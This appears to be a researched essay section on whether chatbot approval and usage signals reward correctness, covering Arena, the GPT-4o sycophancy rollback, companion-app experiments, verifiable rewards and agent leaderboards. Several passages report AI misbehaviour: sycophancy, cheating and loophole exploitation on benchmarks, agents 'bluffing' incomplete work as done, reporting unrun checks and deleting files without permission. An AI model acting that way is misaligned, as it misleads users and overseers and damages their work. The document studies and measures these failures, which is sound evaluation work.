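Old Arena prompts are useful for training because some of them recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To see how much Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different shares of it. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts for which an AI judges the answers. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and professional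 subjects.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign that training on Arena data improves a model's performance on Arena rather than its general ability. Arena replied that ArenaHard is not Arena, because its prompts are fixed and people don't vote on the answers. The objection is fair, so the 112% relative gain reported in the paper can't be read as a gain in Arena votes.

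MMLU is also a narrow test of general ability. A model could become much better at following instructions or explaining code without learning more of the facts it tests. Or the model could have learned to write the longer, more heavily formatted answers that AI judges tend to prefer. To find out which, the researchers would have to mark the ArenaHard answers for correctness and compare the three copies on answers of similar length.

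## Immediate approval compared with continued use: GPT-4o and other evidence

In the best-documented case, GPT-4o, a more flattering version of the model won both more approval and more return visits. This counts against the claim that people eventually leave a chatbot that flatters or misleads them, so that continued use rewards correctness even where votes don't. OpenAI has made an argument similar to that claim. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* report, quotes a spokesperson who said the company checks whether users return because "that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

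### What continued use would have to detect

For a wrong answer to cost the developer a user, three things have to happen:

1. The user discovers the error.
2. The user blames the assistant for it, and not bad luck or their own question.
3. The user can switch to another assistant, and does.

As an invented example, suppose users discover 30% of errors, blame the chatbot for half of those, and stop using it because of 10% of the errors they blame it for. The developer then loses a user over 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1.5%, of wrong answers. If the flattering tone of the same answers keeps 2% of users who would otherwise have left, the wrong answers increase use. The hopeful claim therefore holds only if errors drive away more users than pleasing answers keep.

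### GPT-4o's training on user signals

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* report by Sam Schechner and colleagues on how OpenAI trained the model. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers to compare, and OpenAI used their choices in training. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization".

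People who worked on the model told the *Journal* that early versions with heavy training of this kind improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Yet an anonymous version did far better on Arena than they had expected. Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick also did far better there than expected a year later. The training also increased the number of daily ChatGPT users, by what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

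The *Journal*'s sources are anonymous, and its report gives no test scores or user numbers. GPT-4o could also handle speech and images, which may explain part of its popularity. Even if the account is right that the model became more popular without becoming much more capable, that doesn't show it became less accurate.

### The April 2025 update

By April 2025, OpenAI had come to treat the rate at which people returned daily or weekly as an important measure. Engineers built many versions of an update to GPT-4o and picked the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

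OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also changed the chatbot's memory and its use of newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy, and the results of the other tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users who had tried it liked it.

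OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that the model flattered them excessively. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

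The restored version, which dated from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic and annoying. But the March version was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones, and OpenAI did not want to lose those improvements.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Many users found the new model cold, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

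In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The Daily Upside reports that Google's chatbot, Gemini, grew from 450 million users in July to 650 million in October. The *Journal* links Google's gains to a popular image generator, so they are not evidence that people were leaving ChatGPT over wrong answers.

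In December, Altman declared a "code red". In a memo, he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and gave the top place on Arena as an example of what he wanted. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, takes this to mean pursuing engagement even if that means more sycophancy. The published extracts contain no such instruction, and OpenAI says it has adjusted its training so that user feedback can't become too powerful. A spokeswoman added that the company balances feedback with expert review and safety testing.

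OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, and the model's remaining users protested again. They made up 0.1% of ChatGPT's users on a given day, or about 100,000 people if ChatGPT had 100 million daily users, as Fortune (2026) assumes. The number may be higher, since Fortune (2025) reported 800 million weekly users two months earlier. By then GPT-4o was no longer the default and people had to pay for it, so the low share doesn't show that most people had tired of its manner.

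### Did falling use correct the model?

The A/B test is the strongest evidence in the case. It compared the versions directly, so a general rise in ChatGPT's popularity could not explain HH's lead. Users preferred HH and were more likely to return to it, yet OpenAI withdrew it within days. A developer who looked only at return visits would also have made the mistake of releasing it.

Use might have fallen later, once people tired of the flattery. The published accounts do not give the test's length, and a few days or weeks would be too short for many people to act on bad advice and regret it. But the sycophantic March version remained the default until August, and neither news report describes OpenAI changing it because users left during those months. New users were still arriving, so total user numbers might not have shown a loss of existing users.

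Public complaints and internal review led to the rollback. OpenAI says it watched usage and feedback over the weekend, but it attributes its decision to the model's behaviour and does not mention people leaving. Complaints worked quickly because the flattery was easy to spot and mock in public. A wrong answer in a private chat is much less likely to attract such attention. Complaints also do not reliably favour accuracy, since in August they helped bring back the more agreeable model.

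Use may be the worst guide to benefit among the heaviest users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Some had been using it for many hours a day, which would look like success if measured by return visits. OpenAI and others say it is still unclear how much chatbots contribute to such crises.

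OpenAI and MIT researchers had also studied the wellbeing of ChatGPT users, including 981 people who used it for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The MIT Media Lab stresses that this is a correlation, and lonely people may be more likely to use chatbots heavily.

### Why use can rise while users lose

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe this difficulty more generally in *The Inversion Problem*. An *inversion problem* arises when a developer wants to know about people's minds, such as their preferences, but has data only on their behaviour. Their example is a smart pantry that orders whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so keeps only small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the bags are always empty and orders bigger ones. More data would help it predict what the owner will eat without showing what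 they would like to eat.

An earlier mathematical model shows how far use and benefit can separate. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine someone scrolling through items on a social media platform. The person has an impulsive side and a considered side, and only the considered side's benefit counts as welfare. For anyone who chooses to visit, the averages are

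items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here v is the value of an item to the considered side, and W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere. After each item, q is the chance that the considered side still wants more, and p is the chance that impulse carries the person on to the next item regardless. The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit the person wants, and the second covers the rest, which only wastes time.

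Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.8, and the platform makes its content steadily harder to put down:

| Pull of impulse (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Above about 0.71 | 0 | 0 (the person stops visiting) |

A person's visits grow by almost half while the benefit from them nearly disappears, and then the person quits without warning. The platform in this model is trying to make people happy but fails because it misreads their behaviour. If the platform improves only the quality of its items, use and benefit rise together. If more compelling items are also more valuable, the two can rise together for a while before they diverge.

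The person in the model eventually leaves because they know roughly what a visit is worth to them. Someone who has unknowingly taken bad advice from a chatbot doesn't know this, so they may stay even longer than the model predicts. Many people also come to chatbots with a task to finish, which is less true of social media. A correct answer may end the conversation after one message, while a nearly correct one may lead to ten more. A developer who treats long conversations as success would be rewarding the worse answer.

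### Field experiments on a companion app

Published experiments that train a chatbot on different signals and then count who returns are rare. The most detailed comes from Chai, an app where people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, had a small language model write four replies at a time and used a reward model to pick one. They trained reward models to predict different things and compared each with the same chatbot without a reward model. The table shows the percentage change in conversation length and in the share of new users still active on day 30:

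| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |
| At least two stars out of four | +8.7% | – |
| At least three stars | +9.8% | – |
| Four stars | +1.2% | – |

The results in the first three rows come from one experiment, and the star-rating results come from another, which did not measure whether users returned. In the first experiment, the reward model that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at bringing users back. Avoiding replies that users would reject by asking for a different one was about twice as effective. Such a request is an immediate judgment, much like a thumbs-down, so a form of immediate approval did predict continued use in this experiment.

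Praise seems to have been less useful than complaints. Selecting for four-star replies barely lengthened conversations, and the margin of error includes no change. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so the top rating did little to separate good replies from ordinary ones. OpenAI similarly says a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, while user feedback can favour agreeable answers. If this holds more widely, developers could use ratings to find failures without training models to produce replies that win praise.

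None of these results concerns correctness, because a fictional character's replies are rarely right or wrong. Some influences on use were unrelated to content. For example, an extra second's delay before each reply shortened conversations by 3%. Chai tested its own product, and the published paper is unfinished, with an X in place of some figures.

A later Chai paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), says that retention may not match what a developer cares about. But it proposes measuring the time people spend with the chatbot instead, which is no better a measure of correctness.

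*Audrey* (2020) describes a chatbot that Amazon's customers could talk to through Alexa and then rate. Longer conversations had only slightly higher ratings. Returning customers gave higher ratings than new ones, but this could be because people who disliked the chatbot didn't come back.

### Studies over three and four weeks

Two recent trials followed people long enough to see whether the appeal of a pleasing manner fades. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Most of them had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, while a control group had none. The researchers chose situations in which agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

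People found the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one throughout, and they increasingly felt that it understood them. They also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Yet they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who had used the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

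These results go beyond the single conversations in which people said they would use a flattering AI again. The comparison was also with a neutral chatbot instead of a hostile one. However, the researchers had removed validating language from its replies, so it was probably less agreeable than an ordinary commercial product.

About 16% of the people in the AI groups dropped out, and the rate did not differ significantly between versions. This is weak evidence about continued use, because participants earned a bonus for finishing all the sessions. In a separate test of free choice, 500 people tried all three versions and picked one to continue with, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Those who did were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice, but they were more likely to say it understood them best.

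The other trial gives the hopeful claim more support. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of a Meta model to make it behave more or less as if it wanted a relationship with the user. The warmest versions claimed to have feelings and told users about themselves. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday and rated it on scales from 0 to 100.

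In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones. By the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points, partly because people had come to like the reserved versions more. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed at any stage. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, the kind developers usually train on, overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

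But even as the appeal faded, people with relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and this feeling grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. If people keep returning to a chatbot they enjoy less and less, a count of return visits will not show the decline. The trial could not test this directly because participants followed a fixed schedule.

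The sense of being understood by the AI grew in the American trial but declined in the British one, most steeply with relationship-seeking versions. This is the one point on which the two trials' results conflict. Agreement may stay appealing for longer than professed friendship. The topics may also explain some of the difference, since about half of the British participants discussed politics. Neither trial checked whether the AI's statements were correct, and three or four weeks may be too short for the effects of a bad decision about a friend to appear.

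### Coding and other tasks where errors show

Continued use should track correctness best where errors show quickly and users can easily compare assistants. Tasks differ a great deal in this respect:

| Task | Does the user discover an error? | Do they blame the assistant? | Can they switch easily? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a program | Often within minutes, when it fails to run | Usually | Yes |
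| Cooking from a recipe | Usually the same day | Perhaps, or their own cooking | Yes |
| Settling a point of history | Seldom | Yes, if they find out | Yes |
| Handling a quarrel with a friend | Seldom, since they can't see how else it might have gone | Seldom | Less so, if they feel attached to the chatbot |

The market for coding assistants is consistent with this pattern. The Daily Upside says that Anthropic's Claude won business customers through its coding ability, and the report that Low reproduces puts Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI among corporate clients, although ChatGPT was far more popular with the public. Goedecke also observed that programmers favoured Claude Sonnet despite its poor leaderboard results. None of these sources measured whether customers left an assistant because its code was wrong, and companies may also choose a supplier for its price, security or existing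 contracts.

Even in coding, continued use reflects only the errors that people find. A program may run as expected but contain a security flaw that nobody notices for a year, and by then the customer may have renewed their AI subscription.

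## Signals that reward being right: checkable tasks, expert grading and developers' own tests

Besides tracking approval and return visits, developers train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and they run their own tests for flattery and dishonesty. Some newer leaderboards score models on what they did during a task or on experts' grades of their answers. All of these signals can favour a right answer over a pleasing one, but they work best where somebody can establish which answer is right.

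### Training on tasks that a program can check

In RLHF, a reward model predicts which answer people would prefer. For mathematics and code, a developer can replace it with a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In its simplest form,

reward = 1 if the answer passes the check, 0 if it fails

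Suppose a model tries to solve an equation eight times and succeeds twice. Training makes the two successful lines of reasoning more likely and the six failures less likely. A correct answer scores 1 however it is written, so headings, warmth and confidence don't raise the score. If all eight attempts fail, the model usually learns nothing, because no attempt did better than the rest.

IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* credits this method with many of the recent gains in AI reasoning. But an answer can pass a check without being right. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model was rewarded for passing two simple automatic tests, and after training its faulty programs fooled people more often.

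The nonprofit Center for AI Safety built the CheatBench benchmark to measure how often models take such shortcuts, for example by finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. IT Brew reports a cheating probability of 78% for xAI's Grok, 75% for Google's Gemini, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The rates in ordinary use are probably lower, because a test of cheating has to offer chances to cheat.

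A reward of 1 or 0 also gives no credit for "I don't know", so it encourages guessing in the same way as the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes a factual test that reports hallucinations separately from accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 54% for accuracy and 88% for hallucination, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 43% and 58%. Gemini's two figures add up to more than 100%, so the hallucination rate must be a share of the questions that a model failed to get right. On that reading, the results work out as follows:

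| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if an error costs one point | Score if an error costs two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 40% | 6% | 14 | −27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 33% | 24% | 10 | −23 |

Gemini scores higher if each wrong answer cancels out one right answer, but Claude scores higher if each cancels out two. So even when the correct answers are known, developers have to decide how heavily to penalize errors. Both models are from late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

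### Does it carry over to open questions?

There is only indirect evidence that training on checkable tasks makes models more truthful elsewhere. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness, accuracy improved, but only on the tasks the models were trained on. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had improved at maths and coding but was still sycophantic. Those gains may not have come from automatic checks, but they show that a model can get better at checkable work without becoming less sycophantic.

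Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* tests agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as web search. It has found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but their ability to tell which tasks they will solve has not consistently improved. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which results to check.

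Training on checkable tasks probably has a limited effect on how a model gives advice. A maths check provides no feedback on how to answer someone who asks whether they treated a friend fairly. The manner of that answer still depends mostly on the example answers and preference ratings in the model's training.

### How Agent Arena scores a model

On 4 June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard without pairwise votes. Visitors give an agent a job, such as fixing a program or preparing a report, and the site records what happens. Arena (2026) used five signals at launch. (Bash is a program for controlling a computer with typed commands.)

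| Signal | What counts in the model's favour | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final click on the task is "approve" | User |
| Praise vs. complaint | Explicit praise outnumbers explicit complaints | User |
| Steerability | After a correction, the user accepts the fix | User |
| Bash recovery | The agent needs few further commands to recover from a failed one | Computer |
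| Tool hallucination | The agent never calls a tool that doesn't exist | Computer |

The site assigns a model to each session at random. A model's effect on a signal is then

effect = average outcome in the model's sessions − average outcome across all models

The launch score was the average of the five effects. Suppose users approve 70% of one model's tasks, compared with 60% across all models. Its effect on confirmed success is +10 points, which adds 2 points to its overall score.

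Random assignment prevents a model from scoring well just because it attracts easy tasks or friendly users. It doesn't correct for users who are too easily satisfied, and three of the five signals depended on users' reactions. A user who believes an agent's false claim to have finished will click "approve", much as a voter may choose a confident wrong answer.

Agent Arena's users have an advantage over voters, because many of them need the result and will open the file or run the program. But in one week's sample of 160,480 tasks, only 26% involved writing and debugging code. Errors are harder to see in research and lookup, which made up 11% of tasks, and in planning and brainstorming, which made up another 11%.

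Signals from behaviour can also reward the wrong thing. Until 30 September, Arena measured steerability only after a user had corrected the agent. An agent that made 20 mistakes and fixed 18 of them when told would have scored 90%, while one that made only two and fixed one would have scored 50%. The revised score covers every turn that Arena can judge, so an agent gets credit for needing no correction.

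The bash score had a similar flaw, since it measured recovery from errors and gave no credit to an agent that made none. The old rules also mistook some correct tests and empty searches for failures. On 12 October Arena replaced the score with the number of failures per command and had a language model identify them. Arena had reported two weeks earlier that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do, though deciding why a command failed depends less on taste.

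### Agent rankings compared with the text board

The agent and text boards give clearly different rankings for Claude Opus 4.6. Doroshenko, who compiles benchmark results in a newsletter, recorded that it led the text board until Claude Fable 5 overtook it in June 2026. By then, Anthropic had already released two successors, Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In a September copy of Arena's text board, Opus 4.6 still scored 1505, only one point behind Fable 5.

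On the agent board of 13 August, Arena (2026) ranked Opus 4.6 thirteenth of 49 models. Its effect was +6.89%, just over half of Fable 5's +12.01%. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 ranked above it, and Opus 5 was first. People using agents therefore got better results from the newer Opus models, while voters on chat answers had kept Opus 4.6 at the top.

The dates are a few weeks apart, and the boards may have run Opus 4.6 with different reasoning settings. The disagreement also doesn't show that voters were wrong, since a model can write excellent answers and be mediocre at operating a computer. But a developer who judged its newer models only by the text board would have missed much of their improvement in agent work.

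By 22 November the agent board had separate indexes for different kinds of work. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) combined task completion, praise versus complaint, steerability and bash reliability. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on task completion (1,346 to 1,338), but Fable led by 158 points on the full index (1,487 to 1,329). Fable's lead must have come from the other three signals, at least one of which, praise versus complaint, measures approval.

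### The Alignment Index

When Arena launched Agent Arena, it reported that agents sometimes left part of a job undone and presented the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". Users can't penalise a bluff they don't notice. People working directly with a chatbot can correct errors as they arise, but nobody may be watching when an agent skips a step several hours into a job (Fortune, 2026).

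The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on 8 October, counts such failures in session records, including unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions and found that newer generations did better. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had not run.

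Checking an agent's report against the record of its commands is a better guide to honesty than a thumbs-up, because a persuasive false report counts against the agent even if the user believed it. But it only works for claims the record can verify, such as whether the agent ran a test, and not for a prediction that a company's sales will recover next year.

Even with a full record, deciding what counts as a failure takes judgement. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to read records of coding sessions and mark whether each kind of bad behaviour was present, whether that judgement was borderline and whether the case was severe. A case was severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences, such as deploying unreviewed code to production.

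Some independent tests give different results from the Alignment Index. In December, the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that measures, among other things, how often agents exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%. Grok 4.7, one of the best models on Arena's index, did so 50.9% of the time.

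Both results could be correct. Ordinary jobs seldom contain a loophole worth exploiting, so a model that cheats whenever it can might behave well in most real sessions. Arena's index also covers several kinds of failure, and Grok may do well on the others. A buyer who saw only one ranking would get a very different impression of the model depending on which one it was.

### Expert grading and Antidote

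Experts can judge much that a program can't, such as whether a legal argument is sound. Surge AI, which reviewed Arena's votes and criticised them, runs a rival leaderboard called Antidote. Its raters judge which answer a user would still be glad to have a month later. Lawyers grade legal answers, doctors grade medical ones and engineers grade code. Surge says the raters read every word, check citations, run code and can spend hours on a single response.

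Raters grade answers to prompts they sent themselves weeks earlier, often because they were stuck. They know what they wanted from the answer, whereas in other expert reviews the expert can check the facts but has to guess what the user wanted. Many raters also know how the problem turned out, but they don't know how the answers they are grading would have worked, since they never acted on them.

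Surge describes two errors that its raters caught. One answer, about "repairing" dopamine receptors, had headings, a summary table and a link to a medical study after almost every claim. Specialists who opened the links found real papers that had nothing to do with the claims. The other answer recommended towns near Latham, New York, with five restaurants in each. A rater who lived in the area found that most of the restaurants didn't exist.

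Surge says a quick reader would choose the wrong answer "every time" in cases like the first, but it reports no test of this claim. Testing it would require giving the same pairs of answers to ordinary voters and comparing their choices with the experts'.

In its announcement, Surge doesn't report how many raters took part or how often they agreed. Agreement is hard to measure here because a second rater doesn't share the first one's history with the problem. It still matters because Antidote's raters also judge matters of taste, such as the right tone for an apology, and experts can disagree about those as much as anyone. Raters who expect polish to hide mistakes may also grade a correct, well-formatted answer too harshly.

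Antidote also serves Surge's commercial interest. Surge sells ratings and training data, and Antidote makes free public votes look worthless and expert judgement essential. Surge advertises on its website how its training improved an Nvidia model.

Arena has a commercial interest too. Arena (2026) reports annualised revenue of $100 million, and in *Arena as Live Benchmark for Agents*, Sacra expects Arena's agent data to be useful for private tests and for tuning models before release.

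### Developers' own tests and limits

Developers can run sycophancy tests like those of Sharma and colleagues on each new model to see whether the problem is growing. They publish some such results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models.

Developers' own tests find only what the developers thought to look for. OpenAI, for example, had not tested for sycophancy before releasing the GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew. The results are also self-reported, and each developer chooses its prompts, its scoring and what to publish, so one developer's rate of sycophancy can't be compared directly with another's.

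Developers' reports on their own models sometimes include bad results. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the Sol version was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take "severity level 3" actions in simulated use, meaning actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI released the model anyway. Fortune reports that several developers then complained that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files, so the test had picked up a real problem.

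Outside tests offer a partial check. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results, though Anthropic focused more on harmful actions than on everyday flattery. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models from various developers in 904 scenarios on honesty, manipulation and other topics. An AI scored the answers, and the researchers checked its scores against those of human judges.

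That study also found a general factor, with models that did well on one kind of behaviour tending to do well on others. If this holds more widely, honesty on checkable questions would be some evidence of honesty elsewhere. But a single AI scorer consistently biased towards certain models could produce part of the same pattern.

Developers can also limit how much user feedback counts in training, as OpenAI says it has done, though outsiders have no way to verify this. A simple formula shows what a limit can do:

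total reward = m + w × u

Here m is the score from the developer's main reward signal, u is predicted user approval, and w is the weight given to approval. Suppose a right answer beats a wrong one by 1 point on m but loses by 2 points on u. With w at 0.2, the right answer still leads by 0.6 points. With w at 0.6, the wrong answer leads by 0.2 points. A low weight therefore protects correctness when the main signal scores right answers above wrong ones. If the main signal scores two answers equally, the one with higher predicted approval wins, however small w is.

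### Advice, disputed judgements and facts that users can't check

The main signal is most likely to score two answers equally when they give personal advice. No program can test whether a woman should apologise to her sister, and a counsellor grading the answer would have heard only one side. A developer could instead give the model each sister's account in a separate conversation. If the model told each sister she was right, it would be flattering at least one of them. This test would reveal inconsistency without anyone deciding who was at fault, but a model could pass by siding with the same sister both times for a bad reason.

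Disputed political judgements have no answer key either. A program or expert grading answers on whether to adopt a carbon tax would have to take a side. Stray and colleagues avoid this by looking for answers that both sides approve of, but those answers are then judged by approval again.

Facts are different, because somebody usually knows them even when the user doesn't. In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that combines votes with factual accuracy, with adjusted scores for text and search. This could lower a model's score for errors that voters miss. It will work best for well-documented facts, but many of the facts people ask about are local, recent or obscure. Antidote's rater caught the invented restaurants around Latham because the rater lived nearby, but someone planning to move there from another state would lack that local knowledge.
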